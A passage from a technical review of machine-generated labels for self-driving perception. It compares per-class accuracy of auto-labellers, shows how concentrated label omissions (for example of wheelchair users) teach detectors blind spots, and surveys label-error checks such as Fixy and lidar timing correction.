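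An average can also rise while the results for the most vulnerable people get worse. Tempfli and colleagues ran VESPA with two different image detectors and trained a student on each set of labels:

| Class | Grounding DINO | OWLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 74.0 | 68.5 |
| Car | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Bus | 27.6 | 32.9 |
| Motorcycle | 20.1 | 26.3 |
| Truck | 18.0 | 20.1 |
| Bicycle | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| Construction vehicle | 2.3 | 1.1 |
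| Trailer | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| **Mean** | **24.8** | **26.0** |

A developer who looked only at the mean would choose OWLv2 and lose 5.5 points on pedestrians. With either detector, the student would detect almost no bicycles correctly. Some of these failures may come from confusion between bicycles and motorcycles, but the score was still only 15.6 when the researchers merged the two classes.

The score without classes, 53.0, hides even more than the mean does, because it treats all objects as one group and common objects dominate it. In the researchers' second dataset, from a city, 80% of the about 120,000 objects that people labelled are cars or pedestrians. A labeller that missed every motorcycle, scooter, trailer and tram but found everything else would have a recall of 96% on this dataset.

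The remedy is to report recall for each class separately, along with the number of objects in that class. The number matters because in a class with ten objects, one more miss lowers recall from 90% to 80%.

### Small and distant objects

The second dataset also shows how accurate VESPA's labels are when objects cover few pixels. Its lidar is denser than that of nuScenes, but every camera except the front one records only about 380 by 240 pixels. The scores here measure VESPA's own labels against human labels. They are lower than the student's scores partly because the researchers gave every label the same confidence, and average precision is higher when a labeller ranks its doubtful boxes last.

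| Class | nuScenes | Dataset with low-resolution cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 17.3 | 15.1 |
| Pedestrian | 40.0 | 10.8 |
| Bicycle | 8.1 | 1.5 |

The score for cars fell by an eighth and the score for pedestrians by almost three quarters. Tempfli and colleagues attribute the overall drop to the cameras. A pedestrian who is 12 pixels wide in one camera's image is only 3 pixels wide in the image from a camera with a quarter as many pixels across the same view. The additional lidar points could not make up for this, because VESPA labels only objects that a camera model has already found.

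Distance has a similar effect. On TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from trucks with human labels up to 150 metres away, a student trained on VESPA's labels scored 27.5 for pedestrians, 18.7 for vehicles and 4.6 for bicycles, compared with 75.1, 49.0 and 15.6 on nuScenes with the same three classes. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the whole drop can't be attributed to distance, but the supplement to the 2026 version of *VESPA* also describes the full-range TruckScenes results as clearly worse than those within 50 metres on the same dataset.

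The supplement gives two reasons: image models perform poorly on objects that look small, and the effect of calibration errors grows with distance. An error of half a degree in the camera's direction shifts a point sideways by 35 centimetres at 40 metres and by 1.3 metres at 150 metres.

UniLiPs lost less accuracy with distance, probably because it finds boxes from moving lidar points and does not need a recognisable image. Ghilotti and colleagues trained a detector on highway recordings with 20% human and 80% machine labels. Within 25 metres it scored 26.5, compared with 34.5 for one trained only on human labels. The gap narrowed when they extended the area to 70 metres, where the scores were 25.3 and 30.1.

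This result is limited because the larger area includes the nearby objects again, and because the experiment doesn't show how well the human 20% would have done without the machine labels. The quality of the machine labels clearly mattered, though. When the researchers replaced them with labels from another automatic method, ICP-Flow, and kept the human share at 20%, the score within 25 metres fell to 3.6.

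UniLiPs' boxes scored 31.0 when compared directly with human ones at distances of up to 250 metres. The match threshold was 6 metres, longer than most cars, so a box could count as correct even if its centre was in the next lane.

### Hidden vehicles and mistaken people

Partly hidden objects are difficult for people too, and a machine can sometimes label them better. A person who fits a box to lidar points tends to end the box where the points end. Chen and colleagues at Aurora found cases in which their VLM gave better vehicle dimensions than the first human labels. In one, another vehicle hid the front half of an SUV, and the human label was 62 centimetres too short. The VLM identified the SUV as a second-generation Volvo XC90 and gave its factory length. In another, the human label for a Cadillac sedan was 35 centimetres too short.

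These two examples don't show that the VLM is generally better at hidden vehicles. The researchers found them by examining the largest differences between the model's answers and the human labels, and only a small number of those differences were human errors. They give no error rate for hidden vehicles. This search would have missed cases where the model and the labellers were wrong in the same way.

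The VLM is less accurate for vehicles that no longer match their factory dimensions. It flagged 17% of the vehicles as damaged or modified, for example with raised suspension or cargo racks. The average height error was 14 centimetres for these vehicles and 6 centimetres for the others, so developers can use the flags to help choose which boxes to check.

Some differences between machine and human labels are not errors. The model's boxes, seen from above, had an average IoU with the human labels of 0.88 on Aurora's data but only 0.77 on Waymo's public dataset. Chen and colleagues found that Waymo's labels can include mirrors and antennas, which the factory dimensions leave out. The label of one Toyota Prius was 40 centimetres wider than the car's factory width, and the label of a Ford pickup was 92 centimetres too tall, apparently because of an antenna. Someone who took Waymo's labels as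 the truth would conclude that the model was bad at measuring width.

People also overlook objects that machines find. In VOC, Griffin and colleagues noticed that their machine labellers had marked a person behind a desk and bottles attached to bicycles, none of which had a human label. Scoring the machine against the human labels counts these correct boxes as errors, which lowers its measured precision. This is another reason to use a gold set, but the experts who label it also need to know whether to include objects seen in mirrors.

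### Night, weather and unfamiliar people

The results above show how label accuracy varies by class and, in some cases, by distance. They don't separate night from day, rain from dry weather, or children and wheelchair users from other pedestrians. A pedestrian score of 74 could therefore be an average of good results by day and poor ones at night.

Labellers that depend on cameras are likely to do worse in the dark, when a person in dark clothes may barely stand out from the road. Lidar supplies its own light, so a method like UniLiPs should find a walking person about as well at night as by day, though it may not assign the right class. Rain and fog affect both cameras and lidar, because drops on a lens blur the image and drops in the air scatter the laser.

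People who look unlike those in the training data are harder to study because the class "pedestrian" includes everyone, and missing every wheelchair user would barely lower its recall. The closest evidence comes from iMerit, which found that SAM 3 kept missing seven classes, including personal mobility devices. iMerit could see this failure because PandaSet has a separate class for those devices. In a dataset that records only "pedestrian", someone would have to mark which pedestrians are children, use a wheelchair or appear at night before anyone could calculate how many of them the machine had missed.

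## How do label errors reach the deployed system?

Training treats unlabelled space as background, so a missing label deprives the student of an example and also pushes it towards classifying similar objects as background. The harm depends largely on whether the missing labels follow a pattern that the student can learn.

### What the student learns from an omission

A detector checks thousands of candidate positions in each image and gives each a score between 0 and 1. In training, the target is 1 where a label marks a pedestrian and 0 everywhere else. A common penalty for wrong scores is cross-entropy, which for a score p is −log p if the position has a label and −log(1 − p) if it does not.

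Now take a large group of pedestrians who look alike to the student, and suppose that a share m of them has no label. If the student gives all of them the score p, its average penalty is:

- −(1 − m) · log p − m · log(1 − p)

This is lowest where the slope is zero, which means that (1 − m)/p equals m/(1 − p). Solving for p gives the ideal score:

- p = 1 − m

The student therefore learns how often objects like this one are labeled, not how often they are pedestrians. If 5% have no label, a score of 0.95 gives an average penalty of 0.20. A score of 0.99 would be closer to the truth, but it raises the average to 0.24 because the penalty for each missing label is much larger.

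Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 pedestrians, the labels omit 5,000 of them, and the developer counts every score of at least 0.5 as a detection. The omissions could be spread evenly over all pedestrians, or all fall within a recognisable group of 6,000, such as wheelchair users.

| Omissions | Pedestrians | With a label | Ideal score | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly: everyone | 100,000 | 95,000 | 0.95 | All |
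| Concentrated: wheelchair users | 6,000 | 1,000 | 0.17 | None |
| Concentrated: everyone else | 94,000 | 94,000 | 1.00 | All |

Label recall is 95% whether the omissions are spread evenly or concentrated among wheelchair users. When they are spread evenly, the student model detects everyone, including the people its labels omitted. When they are concentrated, it misses all 6,000 wheelchair users, because the labels omitted 5,000 of them and included only 1,000. If the test labels omit the same people, the student's test score won't reveal the problem.

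The developer could lower the threshold to 0.15 so that it no longer excludes the wheelchair users. But every bush and signpost with a score above 0.15 would also pass, and the vehicle would brake for many of them.

The harm comes from treating unlabelled people as background during training. If the software could skip the 5,000 unlabelled wheelchair users, the other 1,000 would be the only examples of the group, and the software's ideal score for that group would be 1. Some datasets mark "don't care" areas that training can skip, but somebody first has to know where labels may be missing.

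The calculation assumes unlimited data, a student that can recognise the group, and scores that match real frequencies. With limited data, scores vary around their ideal values, so the student may detect some wheelchair users and miss some other pedestrians. A large network can also memorise individual omissions. But a student already trained on another dataset may still detect a group that the new labels omit.

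A student that can't tell wheelchair users apart from other people is safer, because sharper vision could lead it to reproduce the labelling errors more faithfully. Suppose it confuses the 6,000 wheelchair users, of whom 1,000 have labels, with 14,000 people pushing prams, who all have labels. Then 15,000 of the 20,000 people have labels, so the ideal score is 0.75. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the student detects everyone. With only 4,000 people pushing prams, the ideal score would fall to 0.5, exactly at the threshold.

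Scores often don't match real frequencies because many detectors use modified penalties that give more weight to difficult examples. A score of 0.17 might become 0.3, but the order usually doesn't change, so the wheelchair users would still rank below everyone else.

Errors in box position work in a similar way. A student that minimises its average position error learns a typical position for objects that look alike. The errors roughly cancel out if half the labels sit 30 centimetres too far forward and half sit equally far back, but if the boxes of all moving cars sit 30 centimetres too far back, the student learns to put them there.

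### Experiments with deliberate errors

Researchers measure such effects by deliberately damaging good labels, training a detector on them and comparing its score with that of a detector trained on the original labels. Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection*, using a small detector and two driving datasets, BDD and KITTI. The scores below are mean average precision for detectors trained on a tenth of each dataset (598 images for KITTI).

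| Damage to the labels | KITTI | BDD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 18.7 |
| 20% of boxes removed | 41.9 | 16.7 |
| 50% of boxes removed | 29.4 | 13.9 |
| Boxes slightly moved and resized in 20% of images | 39.4 | 15.9 |
| The same with twice the distortion | 35.0 | 15.1 |
| One spurious box added per image | 41.6 | 18.3 |
| Five spurious boxes added per image | 33.3 | 17.3 |
| 20% of objects given a random class | 35.9 | not tested |

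The researchers conclude that omitted boxes do the most harm. This was true in the heavier-damage version, but that version removed 50% of all boxes and distorted the boxes in only 20% of the images. In the lighter version, which removed 20% of boxes and distorted the boxes in 20% of images, distortion lowered the score more than omission did on both datasets. On KITTI, random classes lowered it even more than distortion did.

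*Universal Noise Annotation* (Ryoo, Jo and colleagues, 2023) found the same order on COCO, a dataset of everyday photos. With each kind of error at 20%, wrong classes lowered the score of 37.4 by 2.4 points, misplaced boxes by 2.0, omissions by 1.3 and spurious boxes by 0.9. All four kinds together lowered it by 10.8 points, much more than the sum of the separate losses. At 5%, the combined loss of 1.7 points was about equal to the sum.

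This order is a poor guide to danger on the road. Mean average precision gives a wrong class and a missed object similar weight, although a vehicle that mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian has still detected a person. The measure also depends only on how the scores rank, not on their size. If random omissions lowered every score from 0.95 to 0.45, mean average precision would not change, but a vehicle with a threshold of 0.5 would detect nothing. Ryoo and colleagues observed that confidence scores tended to fall when labels contained errors, and they warn that mean average precision may not fully reflect this.

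The experiments also provide little evidence about blind spots, because Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues removed boxes at random, uniformly across the dataset. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) compares earlier methods of generating label errors and reports that several assume errors follow uniform or normal distributions. Random omissions are the harmless case in the calculation above, so the measured losses probably come from limited data and could be a poor indication of what the same number of concentrated omissions would do.

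### Omissions that follow a pattern

Real omissions follow a pattern. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had people search 1,497 KITTI images again for pedestrians. Outside the "don't care" areas, they found 341 pedestrians missing from the original human labels, compared with 896 that had labels. Almost three quarters of the missing pedestrians were less than 40 pixels high. A student model can easily recognise small size, so it could learn to miss small pedestrians too.

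A year later, many of the same researchers relabelled all 7,481 of these KITTI images for seven classes and tested detectors against both sets of labels. Penquitt and colleagues compared detectors trained on the original KITTI labels with ready-made detectors that find objects when given their names.

| Detector | Trained on KITTI | Score on original labels | Score on fuller labels |
|---|---|---|---|
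| RT-DETR | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLO-World | No | 19.9 | 24.4 |

Training on incomplete labels probably taught the three KITTI-trained detectors to ignore the kinds of objects that the labels left out. Those three lost points when the missing objects were added, while the ready-made detectors gained points and Grounding DINO overtook all three. If the added objects were simply too hard to see, the ready-made detectors should have lost points too.

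The size of the drop is less certain. Part of it reflects new labelling rules, because the new labels include objects in KITTI's "don't care" areas, where the original labellers had deliberately not drawn boxes, and many of the other boxes also moved. The original Cityscapes labels missed 11% of visible objects, compared with 42% for KITTI, and the trained detectors scored slightly higher on the fuller Cityscapes labels.

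The best evidence for machine labels comes from Griffin and colleagues. Their student model, trained on machine labels, failed completely on riders and motorcycles, even though human labels for the same images were enough to teach both classes.

### Cleaning the labels and training again

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues also tried to repair the damaged labels automatically. They trained a detector on the damaged labels, then ran it on the same images and on blurred, mirrored or noisy copies. If the detector found an unlabelled object in the same place every time, the software added a label. If no detection overlapped a label, even counting detections with confidence as low as 0.1, the software deleted the label. If a stable detection fitted a label poorly, the software replaced the label with the detection. The researchers then trained a new detector on the repaired labels.

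| Damage to the KITTI labels | Score before repair | Score after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spurious box per image | 41.6 | 46.8 | 93% |
| Boxes slightly distorted in 20% of images | 39.4 | 45.7 | 81% |
| 20% of objects given a random class | 35.9 | 42.6 | 59% |
| 20% of boxes removed | 41.9 | 43.9 | 38% |

Omissions were the hardest errors to repair. The researchers explain that the software adds a box only where it does not overlap with an existing label, which rules out many objects in crowded scenes. A more basic limit is that the detector proposing the missing boxes has learned from the same incomplete labels. If the omissions are random, it can still recognise most pedestrians. But if it had learned to give wheelchair users a score of 0.17, it would rarely propose a box for one.

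On the original KITTI labels, with no errors added, the method found 20 missing objects of all classes in 598 images, and retraining improved the score by only about half a point. The 2025 human search found 228 missing pedestrians in 1,497 images, or about 91 per 598, even though it counted only those at least 25 pixels high and outside the "don't care" areas. The two groups used different images and rules, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but the small gain from retraining doesn't prove that the labels were almost complete.

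Discarding every image with a known omission can make the trained model worse. In another test, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues trained a student model on 598 human-labelled KITTI images and 5,268 machine-labelled ones. When they removed the machine-labelled images with missed objects, the total fell from 5,866 images to 2,668, and the student's score fell from 48.5 to 47.5. Keeping every image and correcting the position of the machine's boxes raised the score to 52.2.

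### When the student becomes the next labeller

Developers often use the trained student to label more recordings and then train another student on those labels. This is called self-training. It can produce labels for a large dataset from a small amount of human labelling, but every round also passes on the mistakes of the previous one.

In the calculation from the beginning, wheelchair users have a score of 0.17 after the first round. The student labels only objects that score at least 0.5, so no wheelchair user has a label in the second round, and the next student's ideal score for them is 0. Phantom objects can become permanent in the same way. If 60% of the reflections in shop windows have the label "pedestrian", the student gives them all a score of 0.6 and labels them all, and the next student learns a score of 1.

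The same process repairs evenly spread omissions. Pedestrians with a score of 0.95 are all above the threshold, so they all have labels in the second round. Self-training therefore tends to push each recognisable group towards having all its members labelled or none. In practice the change is more gradual because scores vary within a group.

A higher threshold would keep out the reflections. But if 20% of pedestrians lack labels at random, the ideal confidence score for a pedestrian is 0.8, so a threshold of 0.9 would remove them all. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues saw a milder effect on BDD, where a threshold of 0.9 for the machine labels lowered the student model's score by about 3 points.

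Another experiment measured how a weak teacher affects each class. The teacher trained on 698 human-labelled BDD images, then labelled about 68,000 more and missed 64% of the objects in them. The student trained on both sets.

| Class, from most to least common | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 35.6 | 36.6 |
| Traffic sign | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Traffic light | 7.8 | 9.1 |
| Pedestrian | 17.1 | 13.6 |
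| Truck | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| Bus | 24.7 | 23.9 |
| Bicycle | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Rider | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Motorcycle | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The student improved on the three most common classes and got worse on the other six. The score for pedestrians fell by a fifth, but the mean fell by less than one point, which a developer could easily accept in exchange for better car detection.

A model's tendency to reinforce its own mistakes is called confirmation bias, and using several models does not automatically prevent it. *Collaborative Learning for Semi-Supervised LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes a baseline in which models simply learned from each other's output, and its performance collapsed midway through training. The paper proposes a method in which several student models work with different representations of the lidar data and each applies its own confidence threshold, so that the strongest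 one does not supply all the labels.

### Students that surpass their teachers

A model trained on machine-generated labels doesn't always inherit all of their weaknesses. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (Bhaskar, Bhattacharya et al., 2025) used the large detector OWLv2 to label three driving datasets, then trained a much smaller detector on those labels. One dataset, ACDC, contains images taken in bad conditions such as fog and rain. The paper's scores are mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

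| Detector | KITTI | ACDC | BDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (OWLv2) | 32.3 | 18.8 | 30.8 |
| Student, ordinary training | 31.1 | 20.1 | 32.1 |
| Student, with filtering | 46.6 | 27.3 | 43.2 |
| Student trained on human labels | 90.3 | 29.6 | 51.9 |

With ordinary training, the student was about as good as its teacher. To improve on this, the researchers trained two students side by side from different random starting values. In every small batch of images, each student selected the boxes it could reproduce most easily, and the other student trained on those. The share of discarded boxes rose gradually to 20% over the first half of training.

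The filter works because networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorise exceptions. A box around an empty patch of road looks like nothing else in the data, so both students have difficulty learning it and the filter discards it. The filter therefore works only when errors are irregular. If the teacher labels every motorcyclist as a cyclist, the wrong class is the regular pattern, and the filter is more likely to discard the few correct labels. The filter also can't add a missing box, because it checks only existing ones.

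On KITTI, even the filtered student was far behind one trained on human labels. Bhaskar and colleagues then replaced some of the machine labels with human ones:

| Share of human labels | Student's score on KITTI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 46.6 |
| 5% | 49.4 |
| 10% | 58.0 |
| 25% | 77.8 |

They attribute the gain mainly to objects that OWLv2 had failed to label, which the student could learn from a few human examples. Filtering can thus remove much random error, but the student needs information from outside the teacher to learn objects the teacher consistently misses.

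On ACDC, the filtered student came within 2.3 points of the one trained on human labels. The paper presents this as a strength of its method in bad weather. But the student trained on human labels scored only 29.6, so the small gap may just mean that the images are difficult for any student of this size.

Using several different teachers is another possible source of outside information. *DINOSTAR* (2025) describes a roadside lidar system whose teachers find objects with statistics and rules of thumb. A student learns from several of them, labels the data itself and then trains a successor. *DINOSTAR* argues that this makes the student more resilient to any single teacher's errors. That is plausible if the teachers make different mistakes, but the student gets no label for an object that they all miss.

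A weak teacher can still help if developers filter its labels carefully. For each machine-labelled image, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues compared the number of detections at a confidence threshold of 0.4 with the number at 0.1. A large difference suggests that the teacher detected many possible objects with low confidence, so the labels probably omit many objects. When they removed the worst half of the BDD images by this measure, the student matched or slightly outperformed its teacher.

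Combining this selection with label repair and extra examples of rare classes produced a larger gain. In an experiment that began with distorted BDD labels, the student's average score over nine classes rose from 13.1 to 15.4, while the original teacher scored 13.6. But a teacher trained with the same label repair and rare examples scored 15.7, so much of the student's advantage over the original teacher came from better human-labelled data.

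### From a missed object to a driving decision

In the vehicle, tracking software links the student's detections from frame to frame, and the planner uses the tracks to predict where everyone will go and choose a path. Tracking can make up for many random misses. Suppose the tracker confirms an object after three detections in five frames, and the student detects a pedestrian in 80% of frames. If the misses are independent, the tracker confirms the pedestrian within half a second in 94% of cases.

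Misses caused by a blind spot are correlated across frames. A wheelchair user looks much the same from one frame to the next, so one low detection score is usually followed by another. The tracker then has no detections to link, and the planner treats the space as free.

A student that has learned to ignore small pedestrians will usually detect them eventually, because they grow in the image as the car approaches, but this may be too late for the car to stop. At 50 km/h, a car with a reaction time of half a second and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop. It stops in time if the student detects the pedestrian at 40 metres, but if detection happens at 20 metres, the car hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

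Other label errors affect the prediction. If the system classifies a cyclist as a pedestrian, the planner may predict a speed of 1.5 metres per second rather than 5, and after two seconds the cyclist is 7 metres further on than predicted. If a parked car's bounding box jumps by 20 centimetres between two frames a tenth of a second apart, the car appears to move at 2 metres per second. Trackers smooth out such jumps, but they can't detect a constant offset, because the object's movement still looks normal.

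A second sensor helps most if its software did not learn from the same labels. If the camera model in a labeller like VESPA misses a wheelchair user, a student model trained on the labels learns to treat the person's lidar points as background, even though the laser measured them clearly. Two sensors with separate student models trained on these labels could then both miss the person.

Some onboard checks need no labels. Software can group the lidar points that rise above the road surface and detect anything solid in the vehicle's path, whatever its class. Radar can also detect an approaching object without classifying it. Such checks also react to steam, spray and drifting plastic bags, so designers have to limit when the checks may trigger hard braking. Lidar checks have less range for small objects because these return few laser points from far away.

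Occupancy models fall between these checks and an ordinary detector. They divide the surrounding space into small cubes and predict whether each one is empty and what fills it. They do learn from labels, but label errors don't affect the two predictions equally. *Can we Trust Unreliable Voxels?* (2026) randomly changed the labels of occupied cubes, sometimes to "empty". With half of the labels changed, the predicted shapes remained largely intact, but the classes were much less accurate than with 20% changed. An occupancy model may therefore still report an obstacle when it has the class wrong. However, these errors were also random. If labels consistently mark wheelchair users as empty space, a model could learn to make the same mistake.

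Onboard software can also check for contradictions over time, such as a tracked pedestrian who disappears in the middle of an open road. This catches objects that the student model loses, but not those it never detected. As a simpler last resort, many slow-moving warehouse vehicles carry a safety laser scanner that stops the motors when anything enters a fixed zone around them, regardless of what the perception system has learned. This is impractical for a car in city traffic, because at 50 km/h the zone would need to reach more than 20 metres ahead and would almost never be empty.

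## How do automated checks find wrong labels?

No automated check can look up what was really on the road. It can only compare a label with something else and report where the two conflict. Developers use four kinds of comparison, and each has its own gaps:

| Check | Finds | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a second model | Omissions, wrong classes, badly placed boxes | Objects that the second model also misses |
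| Consistency over time and with physics | Flickering boxes, broken tracks, impossible sizes and speeds | Objects with no box in any frame, and mistakes that look smooth and plausible |
| Comparison between sensors | Phantom objects, boxes that end too early | Objects that no sensor records clearly |
| Trained error detector, including a VLM that inspects labels | Errors like those in its training data | Unfamiliar and systematic errors |

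Many systems combine these checks. The one that found the unlabelled motorcycle used a second model to propose missing objects and simple physics to rank the proposals.

### A system from 2022, step by step

Kang and colleagues, from Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute, built a system called Fixy for auditors who had time to inspect only part of the data. In 2022, their labels came from people, and detection models were weaker than today's, but the same steps work for machine labels.

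Fixy starts with two sets of boxes for the same lidar recording, one from the labellers and one from a detection model. If two boxes in the same frame have an IoU above 0.5, Fixy treats them as the same object. It also uses overlap to link boxes from successive frames into tracks. It then discards every track that contains a human label, which leaves tracks made up only of the model's boxes. Some of these show real objects that the labellers missed, and the others are the model's mistakes.

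To tell them apart, Fixy estimates how ordinary each track is. It has learned from existing labels how common each box volume and speed is for each class, so it assigns a high likelihood to a car at 50 km/h and a likelihood close to zero to a car at 500 km/h.

Kang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a truck that the labellers missed. Suppose the model reports it in two successive frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. The likelihoods might be 0.37 and 0.39 for the volumes and 0.21 for the speed. The track's score is the average of their logarithms:

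- score = (ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 ≈ −1.17

The score is an average, so Fixy can compare long tracks with short ones. A phantom object whose box doubles in size between frames might have likelihoods of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01, which give a score of −2.93. The truck ranks higher, so the auditor sees it first. To search for phantoms instead, Fixy replaces each likelihood p with 1 − p, which moves the least plausible tracks to the top.

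The researchers tried Fixy on 46 scenes from a commercially labelled public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. They found objects that the labels had missed in 32 of the scenes, and in each of those 32, Fixy ranked at least one real omission among its top ten candidates. The table compares Fixy with a hand-written consistency rule.

| Share of the top ten candidates that were real omissions | Lyft | Internal dataset |
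|---|---|---|
| Fixy | 69% | 76% |
| Hand-written rule, sorted by the model's confidence | 39% | 71% |
| Hand-written rule, in random order | 32% | 49% |

The Lyft figures cover only scenes with errors, and the internal ones come from a single scene that had failed an audit, so an auditor checking every scene would see more false alarms. On the internal data, sorting by confidence worked almost as well as Fixy. The researchers say this is because their internal model was trained on audited labels, which made its confidence more reliable.

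Precision does not show how many missing labels Fixy overlooked, so the researchers searched all of one 15-second scene and found 24 objects without labels. Fixy had ranked 18 of them among the top ten candidates for their class, a recall of 75%. This figure comes from only one scene, though the researchers consider that scene typical.

They also used Fixy to find mistakes in a model's own output, which is closer to checking machine labels. After they removed the mistakes that hand-written rules could catch, 82% of Fixy's top ten candidates in five Lyft scenes were real errors. The figure was 42% for uncertainty sampling, which selects the predictions that the model is least sure about. The model's confidence was as high as 95% in some of the errors Fixy found, so a team that reviews only low-confidence machine labels would miss them.

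Fixy's main weakness is that it ranks ordinary objects above unusual ones. A wheelchair user or a truck with an oversized load has an unusual volume, so a missing label for either could rank too low for an auditor to reach it. Fixy also ignores tracks with only one or two boxes, and it can't flag an object that the detection model didn't detect.

### How much a second model can find

The simplest check is to run another detector over the images and list every box that has no matching label. Penquitt and colleagues tested this in 2026 with Grounding DINO, using the real errors they had found by relabelling public datasets. They compared several ways of choosing which boxes to review. Precision here is the share of flags that point to a real label error, and recall is the share of label errors that get a flag.

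| Method | KITTI precision | KITTI recall | Cityscapes precision | Cityscapes recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unmatched box | 2% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Most confident unmatched boxes | 57% | 62% | 28% | 44% |
| ObjectLab | 41% | 34% | 24% | 39% |
| MetaDetect | 51% | 16% | 24% | 34% |
| Loss inspection | 21% | 25% | 19% | 41% |

Reviewing every unmatched box finds almost all the wrong labels, but on KITTI a person would have to look at about 56 boxes for each error, or roughly 230 boxes per image. Some of these finds are probably due to chance, because an IoU of only 0.1 counted as a match.

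The last three methods use more elaborate scores. ObjectLab scores label quality from the detector's boxes and confidence. MetaDetect trains an additional model to predict which detections are correct. Loss inspection looks for places where the detector's training penalty is unusually high. Sorting by confidence balanced precision and recall better than all three, both here and on two datasets of everyday photos. Loss inspection had to use an older detector, so its results partly reflect that detector.

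This is consistent with the finding that some errors have 95% confidence. High confidence is useful when it comes from a second model whose prediction differs from the label, but it can hide the mistake if it comes from the model that produced the label.

A second model also misses some label errors, however low its confidence threshold. In their 2025 study of KITTI pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues counted 330 errors, including missing pedestrians and badly placed boxes. They lowered the confidence thresholds of two detectors until no further errors turned up. YOLOX found 186 and Cascade R-CNN found 260, missing 44% and 21% of the errors. When the researchers also counted pedestrians less than 25 pixels high, up to 66% of the errors remained undetected. A better ranking can't reveal these errors, because the detector never proposed a box for them. Detections with a confidence above 0.95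 revealed very few errors.

The same study measured what happens after a check flags a possible error. The researchers asked many people short questions about each proposed box instead of asking one reviewer to redraw the label. In the quickest version, 11 people answered whether the box contained a pedestrian. This took 38 seconds of work per box but introduced several hundred new errors. Asking separately whether the object was a real human and whether the person was standing or walking took 57 seconds and introduced fewer errors. The researchers conclude that low-quality correction can add more errors than it removes. A good check therefore helps little if the team accepts its suggestions too easily.

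### Motion and timing

Checks that compare labels across frames often begin with hand-written rules. Kang and colleagues used rules that flag a box with no counterpart in nearby frames, an object that quickly disappears and reappears, and three boxes that overlap. These rules catch unstable labels but miss a mistake that is the same in every frame.

Lidar timing can cause this kind of mistake. A rotating lidar typically takes a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time. The labels should show where every object was at one fixed moment. If a labeller fits the box to points that the laser measured 30 milliseconds after that moment, the box sits 90 centimetres too far ahead. The next box has nearly the same offset, so the track looks smooth.

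Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, used the time of each lidar point to find such errors. Their method first moves the points to where they would have been at the fixed moment. For a car driving straight at constant speed, the calculation is:

- adjusted position = measured position − speed × time difference

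The speed is not known in advance, so the software searches for the speed, position, heading, turn rate and acceleration that fit best over the whole track. It penalises movement that a vehicle could not plausibly make, adjusted points that lie outside the box, and points that are far from the box's sides. It also applies a small penalty to keep the box from being placed too close to the recording vehicle, because the laser reaches only the near sides of an object.

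The researchers, most of whom work for the truck maker Traton, corrected ten recordings from each of three datasets. They found the original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place, mostly in the direction of travel. The errors grew with the object's speed but not with its distance, so nearby vehicles were affected too.

The corrected boxes contained between 18% and 30% more of the adjusted points. This is limited evidence that the corrections are right, because the method is designed to fit as many points as possible into each box, and nobody had an independent measurement of where the vehicles were. The direction of the errors is more convincing, because it matches what the timing explanation predicts. In the Argoverse 2 dataset, the lidar recorded the points after the fixed moment, and the boxes tended to be too far ahead. In the two truck datasets, the lidar scanned most of the traffic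 before that moment, and the boxes tended to be too far back.

Errors of this size can affect which detector looks best. When the researchers added random errors of similar size to the Argoverse 2 test labels, one detector's score fell from 30.5 to 26.0. This drop of 4.5 points was larger than its earlier lead of 2.3 points over the previous best detector.

The method needs the exact time of each lidar point, which most public datasets do not provide, and it assumes the size of each box is correct. It also starts from existing boxes, so it can't find objects that have no box. Fixy could find them only because it used a second model.

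### One sensor against another

Cameras and lidar fail for different reasons, so a conflict between them is worth examining. A life-sized poster on the side of a bus may look like a pedestrian to a camera model, but the lidar shows a flat surface. An unlabeled cluster of lidar points in the road may be a person the camera model missed in the dark. In Fixy, developers can group boxes for the same object from different sensors and add a rule for how often their classes should agree.

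Developers can also check labels with the VLM that Chen and colleagues used to identify vehicles. They can compare the length of a box fitted to lidar points with the factory length of the vehicle in the camera image. This comparison exposed the SUV label that was too short, but few of the large differences came from human error, so a person still has to decide which length is right.

If a distant pedestrian barely shows up in either sensor, the check has nothing to compare. Poor calibration makes correct labels appear to conflict, so reviewers receive many false alarms. The check also works only if each sensor can detect objects without the other. VESPA does not meet this condition, so its lidar can't reveal objects the camera model missed.

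### Learning from planted errors

Developers can train a model to recognise wrong labels instead of writing rules to find them. This requires many examples of errors, and real ones are expensive to collect. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) therefore used errors planted deliberately among good labels. Each object had a 20% chance of triggering an error, which was equally likely to be a deleted label, a wrong class or an additional label for an object that did not exist.

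The error detector learns to mark errors planted in an image's labels. It receives the image, the damaged labels, another model's prediction and, for some datasets, a map of where the labels and the prediction differ. The researchers then tested it on new planted errors and on real ones in Cityscapes.

| Method | Planted: precision | Planted: recall | Real: precision | Real: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
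| Trained error detector | 40% | 96% | 6.6% | 70% |
| Earlier method based on model uncertainty | 18% | 33% | 6.4% | 60% |
| Every difference from the other model | 12% | 43% | 3.4% | 64% |

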